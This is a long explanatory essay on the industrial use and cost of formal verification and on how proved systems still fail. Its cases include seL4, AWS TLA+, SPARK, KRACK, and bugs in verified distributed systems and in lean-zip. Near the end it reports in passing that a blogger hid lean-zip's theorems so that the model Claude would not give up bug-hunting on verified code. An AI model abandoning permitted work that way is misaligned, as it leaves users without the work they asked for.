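The Tokeneer project tested whether a company could use formal methods at an ordinary cost. The US National Security Agency asked the British company Praxis to build software that controls the door of a secure room by checking a visitor's smart card and fingerprint. Praxis wrote a specification in the mathematical notation Z and about 10,000 lines of code in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof. The work took 260 person-days. Independent testers found no faults, although researchers found a few after the agency published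 the project in 2008. The program was small and its developers were experts, so an ordinary team on a large project would find the result hard to repeat.

Professional attackers tested the results of DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. They took over an ordinary small drone, but after researchers rebuilt its software, they could not do so again, even with six weeks and full access to the source code. Researchers then rebuilt part of the software of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, using the seL4 kernel to separate critical functions from an ordinary Linux system that handled the camera. The attackers started with control of the Linux system but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. These tests do not prove that no attack exists, but they are better evidence of security than a developer's opinion.

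The white paper *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) explains why such a design reduces the amount of proof. If the kernel provably limits what each component can do, engineers can treat the Linux system as hostile and verify only the kernel and the few components they have to trust.

In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It computed 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up each step of a division in a table, and five entries were missing. Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost of the error, and afterwards turned to formal proof.

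Division circuits are well suited to proof because an international standard defines the correct result as the exact quotient, rounded in a prescribed way, and there are too many pairs of numbers to test. Intel built up a group that proved such circuits correct. For the Core i7, released in 2008, it used proof as the main check on the part of the chip that does arithmetic and logic, replacing much of the usual simulation.

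### CDIS: a case with unusually good records

Most of these accounts come from people who built the systems or supplied the tools. CDIS is unusual because outsiders could study its fault records. The system shows air traffic controllers in London information about flights, the weather and the state of airport equipment. Praxis delivered it in 1992. Finney (1998) gives its size as nearly 200,000 lines of C and the effort as 15,536 person-days. Specification and design took 2,830 of those days, or 18 per cent.

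No single notation suited the whole system, so the developers described the data and operations in a language called VVSL, the screens in pictures and text, and the communication between simultaneous processes in a third notation. They found it difficult to keep an overview of the three parts. They had also planned to work out formally how the most critical modules followed from the specification, but gave this up, partly because the operations in the design no longer corresponded to those in the specification. While attempting some proofs for the network software, they discovered a fault that testing would have missed. Because they did little proof overall, CDIS is mainly evidence about the value of formal specifications.

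Anthony Hall, who led the development, wrote that formal methods had helped Praxis build the right system at no extra cost. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) used the company's records to examine the effect of these methods in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*. Course notes by Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, summarise the analysis. Pfleeger and Hatton traced about 3,000 pre-delivery fault reports to the modules that developers had to change. Modules with a formal design did not need significantly fewer of these changes than the others, but they did better after delivery and had shown fewer faults in unit tests.

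It is hard to say why. A code audit found that the modules were simple and largely independent of one another, but Pfleeger and Hatton could not attribute this to a particular design method. Formal and informal modules also did different jobs. The informal ones included the user interface, which people may ask to change more often whatever design method was used. Praxis also combined formal methods with other good practices, and Pfleeger and Hatton could not separate their effects. Tian calls the result inconclusive, with some indications in favour of formal methods.

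Praxis later proved much more about the code of iFACTS, a system that predicts the paths of aircraft and warns British controllers of conflicts. It has about 250,000 lines of SPARK and entered full service in 2011. The proofs show that the code cannot fail through errors such as numerical overflow, but not that the predicted paths are right. Tools handled nearly all of the roughly 150,000 proof obligations automatically.

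### How strong is the evidence?

Comparisons between formal and conventional development have often been unfair. IBM specified 37,000 lines of its transaction-processing system CICS in Z. It reported 2.5 times fewer customer problems in that code than in the rest, and a 9 per cent saving in development cost. Finney objects that the rest was probably mostly old code, with problems known from years of use, and that the customer figures covered only eight months. The saving may also leave out the time spent writing the specifications.

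Hall, in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, compares a Praxis project that had 0.04 defects per thousand lines with an average of 1.05 at companies with the highest rating for well-organised development, but this sets one successful project against an average. Students who used formal methods in an experiment also wrote more correct programs, but the University of Waterloo points out that they had chosen to take the course on formal methods, so they may have been better students to begin with.

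Surveys cover more projects but rely on people's judgement. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) evaluated 12 case studies of early industrial use in several countries. Woodcock and colleagues (2009) collected data on 62 industrial projects. Of these, 92 per cent reported better quality and none reported worse. Costs were reported as lower by 37 per cent and higher by 7 per cent, while the rest saw no effect or did not know. The data on all but six projects came directly from participants, which ter Beek and colleagues see as a strength. It is also a weakness, because people who had abandoned formal methods were less likely to take part, and few participants could know what their project would have cost without formal methods.

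Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol surveyed 130 experts on formal methods in 2020. The experts most often blamed slow adoption in industry on engineers' lack of training. Most were academics who had worked on formal methods for years, so they could describe the obstacles well but were hardly neutral judges of the benefits. Research papers have a similar bias. According to slides by ter Beek, 79 of 328 studies of formal methods in railways involved industry. Researchers also seldom publish papers about failed projects.

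There is reasonably good evidence that companies can build large critical systems with formal methods and that some of these systems have been extremely reliable. The evidence is much weaker on whether equally careful teams would have done worse, or spent more, without them. Evidence of reliability may be enough for someone who has to approve a braking system, but a company that can tolerate a few faults also needs to know how formal methods compare with careful work without them.

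### What the successes have in common

The cases are alike in ways that limit how far their lessons apply. The proved parts have a narrow job, such as stopping a train, shutting down a reactor or dividing two numbers, and their requirements barely change for decades, so suppliers can spread the cost over many projects. CLEARSY's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) reports more than 100 person-years of work on Atelier B. That would be far too much for one metro line, but Alstom alone has installed its B-based train control system on more than 100.

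The demand for proof usually came from outside the development team. Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of projects that companies use formal methods only if a standard requires them, a customer insists, or the methods make a job about ten times faster. RATP was such a customer, and the data checks achieved that speedup. Smart-card makers used formal methods because of a security standard, the Common Criteria, but had less need for them after a new version required them only at higher levels of certification. In rail, by contrast, the new European software standard, EN 50716, highly recommends formal methods at every safety level, while its predecessor did so only at the upper ones.

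Without this pressure, even technically sound projects can fail. CLEARSY and the chip maker STMicroelectronics developed a way to derive circuits from proved models. These circuits needed about as many components as conventional ones and passed their tests. But engineers had to describe each system at dozens of levels of detail, and the work occupied the company's best people, so the method found no market. Industrial use of B for software outside the railways has declined in recent years. CLEARSY's *An overview of formal methods for safer systems* (2026) says that industry still uses formal methods only for systems that cannot tolerate any faults.

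The engineers also designed the systems so that they could prove properties of them. They kept the critical part small, avoided programming features that are hard to analyse, and separated it from the rest of the system. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) applies this approach to a neural network used to find free track ahead of a train. The network proposes a path, and a small controller developed in B checks whether the path is physically and geometrically plausible. The work is a proof of concept and does not yet address full certification. The proof covers only the controller, which could still accept a plausible path that is wrong.

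## What has it cost to specify and prove real software?

Companies that use formal verification seldom publish what it cost them. The researchers who verified the seL4 kernel published a good deal, but the figures quoted for their work range from 11 to 25 person-years, and from under $350 to $700 a line. The figures differ mostly because they include different things.

### The seL4 accounts

The team worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and finished its first proof in 2009. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the start-up code, and was about 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle.

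Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the work as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving the kernel correct | 11 |
| Building reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The figure of about 20 person-years therefore covers the proof, the specifications and the tools, while 11 covers the proof alone. Earlier accounts give 25. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, explains that this figure also includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. He attributes about 12 of the 25 to the kernel itself, which may be the 11 plus the half-year spent on specifications. Toby Murray (2015), another member of the team, advised people to use the 2014 figures in response to a claim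 that such a kernel costs 25 times as much as one that nobody has checked at all.

Accounts also differ on the length of the proof. Gernot Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, writes that people wrote only 165,000 of the 200,000 lines and tools generated the rest. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, give a total of over 600,000 lines, but by then the team had also proved security properties and added new features.

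The prices per line are less consistent than they look. Klein gives $700 for all 25 person-years and less than $350 for the 12. The 2014 paper gives $362, but for the whole 22.7 person-years, so it must have priced a year's work at little more than half of Klein's rate. Heiser (2016), in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, puts the cost at under $400 a line without the tools, although the 2014 calculation includes them. The team also estimated that it could verify a similar new kernel for $127 a line, or 8 person-years including building the kernel. That estimate assumes people who already have the expertise and the tools.

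All these accounts compare seL4 with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria, the second-highest of the security standard's seven levels. (The team's first paper misprinted this as $10,000.) Heiser attributes a figure of about $1,000 to Green Hills, which sells its own high-assurance kernel. It was an estimate of the full cost from design to certification, whereas the seL4 figure does not include the price of a certificate. Klein admits that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification mostly concerns security properties and involves more than verification. But he argues that verification is the most expensive part of certification, and that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as any one security property.

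It is also unclear how much more seL4 cost than an ordinary kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* puts it at about five times as much as good conventional engineering, while Heiser's 2016 article says two to three times. The two estimates seem to be based on different comparisons. A standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for a conventional program of seL4's size, and the proof work took five times that, or 20 person-years. Pistachio, an earlier kernel without a proof, took about 6 person-years, while seL4 took 13.7, excluding work on its tools, or about 2.3 times as much. But the seL4 team wrote the kernel itself in 2.2 person-years, and the total including the proof was ten times that.

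### Why a larger specification costs so much more

The team first spent 8 person-years proving that a detailed design of the kernel did only what an abstract specification allowed, then 3 person-years proving that the C code followed the design. About 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage went into invariants, which are properties that every kernel operation must preserve. For example, one invariant that the team added later is that every thread in the queue for the processor is ready to run.

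The work grows so quickly because every operation must preserve every invariant. A kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants therefore has four times as many combinations to check.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, found the same pattern in the length of proofs. They analysed 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof in all. They measured the size of a statement by counting the different definitions in it. If s is the size of the statement and P the number of lines needed to prove it, then roughly:

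> P ≈ a × s²

The constant a varied widely between projects, but within a project, a statement twice as large needed about four times as much proof.

Two further studies of seL4 found that effort rose in proportion to the length of the proof, and that the length of the C code rose in proportion to the length of its specification. If all three relations held for a whole kernel, doubling the specification would double the code and quadruple the work, from 11 person-years to 44. Each line of code would then take twice as much work to prove.

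This calculation goes beyond the evidence, because Matichuk and colleagues compared lemmas within projects, not whole systems. In most cases, the correlation was also much weaker unless they ignored definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. In a later study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, the relation held well in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those.

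seL4's own history also contains a milder case. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, the code of the design grew by 37 per cent. If effort rose with the square of size, the total should have gone up by 88 per cent, since 1.37² is about 1.88. In fact, the extra proof work cost about 32 per cent of what the team had spent on verification until then. The new features needed many new invariants but only minor adjustments to the old ones.

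Dividing a system into parts should reduce the cost. If the effort is a × S² for a specification of size S, then k separate parts of equal size need:

> k × a × (S/k)² = a × S²/k

Verifying four parts separately would thus take a quarter of the work. Heiser deliberately simplifies this argument. The specifications of the parts are usually longer in total than that of the whole, and someone must also prove that the parts work together. He doubts that splitting seL4 would help much, because nearly everything in the kernel depends on everything else.

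A compiler is easier to verify in parts. CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, so its developers could prove each pass correct separately and then combine the proofs. Xavier Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. That is far less than seL4, but the two proofs cover such different things that the difference doesn't measure either team's efficiency.

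The seL4 group tried another way to save work with a file system called BilbyFs. They wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is a correct translation. Heiser reported 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4, though the group had verified only two operations, totalling 500 lines of Cogent. BilbyFs also put about twice as much load on the processor as a handwritten file system. Heiser was confident that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years. By 2025 he did not expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 at significantly lower cost soon (what AI has changed is covered in a later section).

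### Ratios of proof to code

Researchers often compare projects by the ratio of lines of proof to lines of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless in a 2025 article, using a sorting program as his example. Proving only that the output is in order takes a shorter proof than also proving that it is a permutation of the input. The code is the same in both cases, so proving more results in a worse ratio.

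He gives figures for several verified systems, including these four:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 4.8 |

By the measure in the last column, seL4 took three times as much proof as SeKVM. But its specification is 2.9 times as long, so the square relation predicts a proof about 8.4 times as long. The actual proof is slightly shorter than that, at 6.9 times the length of SeKVM's. CertiKOS does not fit the relation at all, because its specification is shorter than SeKVM's but it has four times as much proof. One reason may be that its proof covers concurrent code. Ironclad's developers left much of the proving to an automatic solver. Heiser thinks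 that solvers might cut the effort to about a fifth when they work, but that they can handle only much simpler specifications than seL4's.

There are too few systems to fit a reliable curve, as Heiser himself says. He had also relied on the ratio of proof to code in 2016, when he presented a lower ratio as a sign of Cogent's success. For one of the two file-system operations, there were still 19 lines of proof per line of code.

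### Living with a proof

A proof covers only one version of the code. Whenever someone changes seL4, a program rechecks all the proofs and lists those that no longer work, which the team then has to repair. Small optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, and updating the proof took about a week at most.

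Other changes take much more proof work than their size would suggest. The kernel controls access with *capabilities*, tokens that give a program the right to use something. The team added a capability that the kernel creates when a program receives a message and deletes after a single reply. The change affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but the old proofs relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, so many invariants no longer held. The repairs took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

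Gerwin Klein (2015) told users on a mailing list that predicting verification costs was "a bit of a black art". He wrote that the upkeep was significant but sustainable, and that anyone who wanted a verified feature the team had not planned would have to pay for it. Some experimental features had been waiting a while for verification because they needed more work first. A new version of the proof assistant can also break proofs of unchanged code if a tactic no longer finishes a goal it used to finish.

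The seL4 team sometimes decided that a faster kernel was not worth the extra proof work. seL4 normally finishes what it is doing before it handles an interrupt. By a conservative estimate, the wait could be as long as 481 microseconds, though the longest the team observed was 95. That is too slow for some real-time systems. The team thought it could bring the estimate down to about 60 microseconds if it did not have to verify the result. But the kernel would need more points at which it could pause, and each would add invariants that were mostly hard and laborious to prove, so the team accepted the longer wait.

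The gap was smaller for the kernel's fastest route for passing a message between programs, which took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the best unverified one. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version. But such optimisations often suit only one generation of processors and bring small gains, so they may not be worth the effort.

After the first proof, the developers no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and later proofs took less work. They could prove security properties about the abstract specification and carry the results over to the C. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, which the team thinks is about a tenth of what it would have taken directly on the code. Proving that programs cannot read data without permission took another 40.7 person-months, nearly half of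 it spent changing the specification and repairing the old proofs.

All this work needs people who are hard to find. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai name the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise as the main obstacles in industry, and add that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. Even among the experts on the seL4 team, Klein writes, no one could keep the whole proof in their head.

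### Amazon: checking the design and testing the code

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has mostly used formal methods on its designs. Its engineers began in 2011 with TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport based on set theory and logic. An engineer describes the steps a system may take, including failures such as a server crash, and states properties it should have, such as never losing stored data. A model checker then looks for violations. The engineers wanted to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred lines.

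*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* covers ten large systems and reports that engineers at all levels learned TLA+ and got useful results in two to three weeks. The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs, and had tested the code with lost, repeated and reordered messages. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten computers, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, and the shortest example had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the error, and the designer is convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it.

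In another case, engineers had found a bug only after months of testing, and had designed and reviewed a fix. A colleague spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it. The model checker found the bug within seconds. It then found a different way the bug could occur even with the fix, so the team had to design a stronger fix.

Other engineers have found TLA+ harder. Brooker and Desai report that many struggled with it because it resembles mathematics more than programming. In the slides for *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) count more than 100 models in the company's code but call its use sporadic. Typically, an engineer with a difficult problem hears of TLA+, learns it alone in less than a week, fixes the design and moves on. They note that there may be survivorship bias. People who gave up would not appear in these accounts, so the estimate of two to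 three weeks is probably too low for an average engineer.

Since 2019 Amazon has developed a language called P, in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages, which is how most of the engineers already think of their systems. The team behind S3, Amazon's storage service, used P when it changed the service so that customers could read the new version of a file immediately after storing it. Checking the design revealed several errors early.

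None of this proves that the code follows the design. According to the 2015 article, the engineers do not know whether it does. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, a tool that checks whether the events in a running system's logs are ones the P specification allows. It can detect a departure from the design only if one occurs while the system is recording. Engineers also had no practical way to model some slowdowns, such as when delayed replies make customers' computers repeat their requests, which overloads the system further. They now study these with simulations.

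The speed gained from a precise design can justify the effort of producing it. Engineers modelled how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several computers and saw that they could reduce the messages from two round trips to one and a half without losing any safety guarantees. However, these accounts all come from Amazon's own staff, and they do not compare the total cost with that of similar teams that didn't use formal methods.

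### SPARK: paying for one level at a time

The programming language SPARK lets a company decide how much to prove about each part of its code. Dross, Foliard and colleagues describe five levels in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*. At Stone level, the code follows SPARK's rules, such as its restrictions on pointers. At Bronze level, the tool also guarantees that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value. Silver adds a proof that the code has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or writing outside an array. At Gold level, engineers prove chosen properties, such as that a lift never moves with its doors open. At Platinum level, they prove full functional correctness.

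The French company Thales tried the levels on its own software in 2016 and 2017. Its engineers selected 7,000 lines that governed the main states of a 70,000-line control program. They reached Silver in less than a person-day. Writing the contracts for a safety property took less than another day, and the tool proved them without much trouble. The seL4 team had spent 11 person-years on 7,500 lines of C. The effort differed mostly because the two teams proved different things, as Heiser's warning about ratios would suggest.

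Other trials went less well. Thales engineers allowed five person-days to convert a program to SPARK but did not finish, because it had about 300,000 lines. They had to rewrite code that used features SPARK excludes, especially pointers. In another trial, an experienced programmer had to check a numerical function of fewer than ten lines. Setting up a test took under an hour, while writing a contract and proving it took about ten times as long, and the contract was as long and complex as the code. Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical calculations in the near future. In one of its two studies, it also used 20 days of outside consulting, so getting started took more work than one would expect from the times for single programs.

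Altran, the successor to Praxis, treats Silver as the default for nearly all its SPARK code. It considers Gold when a key property is easy to prove but hard to test, and Platinum mainly for the most critical systems. AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, recommends Bronze for as much code as possible and Gold only for selected parts. Some systems combine levels. In SHOLIS, an earlier project, the developers proved the most critical parts fully correct and the rest only free of run-time errors.

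### How much of the benefit do partial methods buy?

The seL4 team's error records give a rough idea, for one program, of how many errors checking the design can catch. While proving the design, the team made some 500 changes to the specification and the design, about half of them because of bugs. Testing and student projects then exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the team found another 144 while proving it. None of these 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the programmers had followed an already verified design. Checking the design therefore dealt with the deepest errors in seL4 and probably with more than half of all its errors. A few weeks with a model checker would have found fewer of them, since the team spent 8 person-years proving the design and covered all of it.

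Silver-level checks would catch some of the mistakes that remained in the code, but not all. For example, the interrupt controller on an ARM processor returns 0xFF (255) when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel's code tested for this value, but one line tested for zero. That comparison is legal and causes no run-time error by itself, so a tool needs a specification of what the kernel should do with interrupts to catch the mistake.

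Amazon reserves full proofs for software where a single mistake could let an attacker in, such as Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access which data. The team wrote an implementation in Dafny and proved that it has several security properties. But customers run a separate version written in Rust. The team checks that version by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

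## How do systems fail after they have been proved correct?

A proved system can still fail if something in its trusted base is wrong. The specification may describe the wrong behaviour, or the model may leave out a step that an attacker can use. The unverified code around the proved part, the tools, or the underlying software may not behave as the proof assumes. People can also misunderstand what a proof establishes. Each of these has happened, although in some of the best-documented cases the proof was done by hand or nobody had attempted one.

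### Wrong or missing requirements

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. Its braking logic had worked as specified. An A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, with reversers that turn the engines' thrust forwards, and with spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in flight, so the plane's computers released them only when sensors indicated that it was on the ground. For the spoilers, the condition was:

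> Both main landing legs each carry at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.

The reversers needed the weight on both legs, whatever the wheel speed.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and approached about 20 knots faster than usual, with a tailwind well above the permitted limit. To counter a crosswind, the pilot banked to the right, so the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. Four seconds later the crew set the reversers to full, but nothing happened. The left leg came down firmly nine seconds after the right, by which time the plane had covered another 755 metres. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that the computer did not register a landing until the left leg was compressed. Once it was, the spoilers and reversers started to work, and the wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, followed about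 four seconds later. The plane could not stop in the remaining 1,275 metres, and it left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement was that the spoilers and reversers be available on the ground and never in the air. The specification met this requirement only under the environment assumption that a plane on the ground has weight on both landing gear legs or fast-turning wheels on both. That assumption was false for nine seconds, but a proof that the software met its specification would have remained valid throughout the accident. The investigators mainly blamed the crew, who could have abandoned the landing, but also named the braking logic as a factor.

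A looser condition would also have been risky. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Boeing 767-300ER* explains that engineers had tested such deployments only at low speed with the engine idling, so they learned of the most dangerous condition from the accident. Accepting weight on one leg as proof of landing deploys the spoilers sooner in a crosswind, but it also makes a single faulty sensor more dangerous.

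Accidents are too rare to show how often requirements are at fault. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines 87 safety-related software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all found during late testing of the two NASA spacecraft. In about half of them, a function existed but behaved wrongly. These errors arose mostly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Errors in how components interacted came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers.

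Lutz's figures come from software that nobody had proved correct, so they don't measure how often verified systems fail. A proof would probably have exposed some of the errors, since code that contradicts a written requirement cannot pass. But a proof could not have checked the code against requirements that nobody had written. Lutz recommended formal specifications alongside prose ones, which might have helped engineers notice some of the missing requirements. Even so, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers of spacecraft and similar systems keep discovering requirements after deployment.

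### A step missing from the model

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this four-way handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both sides' identities. The encryption method that uses the key also had a security proof. For more than a decade nobody found a serious flaw in either. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker within radio range could decrypt WPA2 traffic without learning the key.

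The attack, called KRACK, exploits the third message of the handshake. After receiving this message, the laptop replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts encrypting. Radio messages can get lost, so if the access point receives no reply, it sends the third message again. An attacker between the two can block the reply, so that the laptop receives the third message again and reinstalls the same key. Each installation resets a counter whose values must never repeat while a key is in use.

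The counter matters because the laptop encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. If the counter repeats, so does the stream. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are two packets, k is the repeated stream, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Anyone who records both encrypted packets can calculate:

> (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

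The stream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or guesses the content of one packet can read the other.

The attack does not contradict the proofs. As Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the key remained secret, and the attacker could not impersonate either side. But the proofs did not model when a device installs the key, so they could not rule out a device installing it twice. Researchers had also separately proved the handshake and the encryption secure, but the attack depended on how the two interacted.

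The standard required devices to accept a repeated third message, so a proof that a device followed the standard exactly would have shown that it accepted the message KRACK relies on. Windows and iOS violated the standard by refusing the repeated message, which protected them from this form of the attack, though Vanhoef could still attack them through a related handshake that distributes a key to the whole network. Some versions of Linux and Android were the most vulnerable because they installed an all-zero key the second time. Their programmers had apparently followed a remark in the standard that suggested erasing the key from memory once it was installed.

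Finding a repair took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted slightly different ones, but in 2018 the two found ways around both. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to reproduce KRACK. It includes repeated messages, an attacker who benefits when a counter repeats, and a power-saving sleep mode, which had helped with some of the attacks even though it seems irrelevant to security. Using Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, they found the known attacks on the unrepaired protocol and proved that certain later countermeasures prevent them. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

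Cremers and colleagues call the 2005 proofs "proof sketches", so KRACK did not expose a gap in a computer-checked proof. But checking those proofs by computer would not have revealed the flaw, because the model left out the second installation of the key. The new model also covers only the design, so a programmer can still make a mistake like the key of zeros.

### Unverified code around the proved part

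Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes. In systems of this kind, several servers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when messages get lost. IronFleet and Verdi also have to cope with servers that crash. They implement well-known protocols for agreeing on the order of operations, and Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee of consistency. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the programs while disturbing the network and the disk. They found 16 bugs:

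| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The *shim layer* is the code that connects the proved part of a program to the network, the disk and the operating system. A proof assumes that this code behaves correctly. In Verdi, for example, each server logged every event to disk. After every 1,000 events, it saved a snapshot of its whole state and emptied the log, so that it could recover quickly after a crash. But the code discarded the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between these steps lost the data. The proof of the protocol assumed that servers keep what they have recorded, and the shim layer broke that assumption.

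Other assumptions failed in similar ways. Chapar's algorithms require a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. In Verdi, a client could put a line break in a command and make the server run a second command placed after the break.

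One of Verdi's failures arose in code that a tool had generated from the proved program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The developers had proved that the function returned the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as a shim-layer bug because the memory is part of the environment the program runs in.

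The two specification bugs caused no failures in the existing programs, but would have let faulty programs pass. If a client sends IronFleet the same request twice, IronFleet carries it out only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank using the altered program might have deducted a payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require repeated requests to be carried out only once. Chapar's error was simpler. Its developers had tested the wrong variable in a check on an example program, so the check always succeeded (a later section returns to inadequate checks and harnesses).

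Researchers found a similar pattern in compilers. In 2011 Yang and colleagues published results from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the compiled versions behave differently, at least one of the compilers is probably wrong. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the tests exposed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. The CompCert bugs were outside its proved optimisation passes, for example in the unverified front-end, which reads the source program. Optimisations are intricate and easy to get wrong, so it is impressive that the tests found no errors there. But errors elsewhere in the compiler can still cause it to mistranslate a programmer's code.

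### Faulty tools and runtimes

Bugs in IronFleet's tools could have made its proofs worthless. A build program called NuBuild ran the verifier on each file and searched its output for the number of errors. If the verifier's underlying solver crashed, the verifier reported no errors and then added a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading before that message and recorded a success. IronFleet was also distributed with incompatible libraries that made the solver crash immediately. Together, these faults let every program pass, including one that asserted something false. Developers would have received a working program with no warning that verification had failed.

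Fonseca and colleagues did not search the parts of the verifiers that do the reasoning, and they found no errors there. The tool errors they did find were ordinary programming mistakes, which developers can catch by giving the verifier a program they know is incorrect and checking that it is rejected.

A proved program also needs a *runtime*, the software that manages its memory and communicates with the operating system while it runs. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and unpacking files, and proved properties of it in Lean. One of the main theorems is:

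> For any data x smaller than 1 gigabyte, decompress(compress(x)) = x.

The guarantee that decompressing a compressed file returns the original is a weak specification by itself, since a program that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it. It also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker will send a file crafted to cause a failure. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format, but none cover the code that reads the header of a ZIP archive.

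The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the language model Claude searched for bugs in the program, lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up because the code was verified. Claude then used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime and a way to crash lean-zip through the archive reader.

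To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. An archive of only 156 bytes can falsely claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data, the largest number that a 64-bit machine can hold. The sum is then:

> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

This is too large for the machine, which keeps only the remainder, 23. The runtime so reserves 23 bytes and reads the file into them, and whatever does not fit overwrites other memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and any program that let an outsider choose such a size was at risk.

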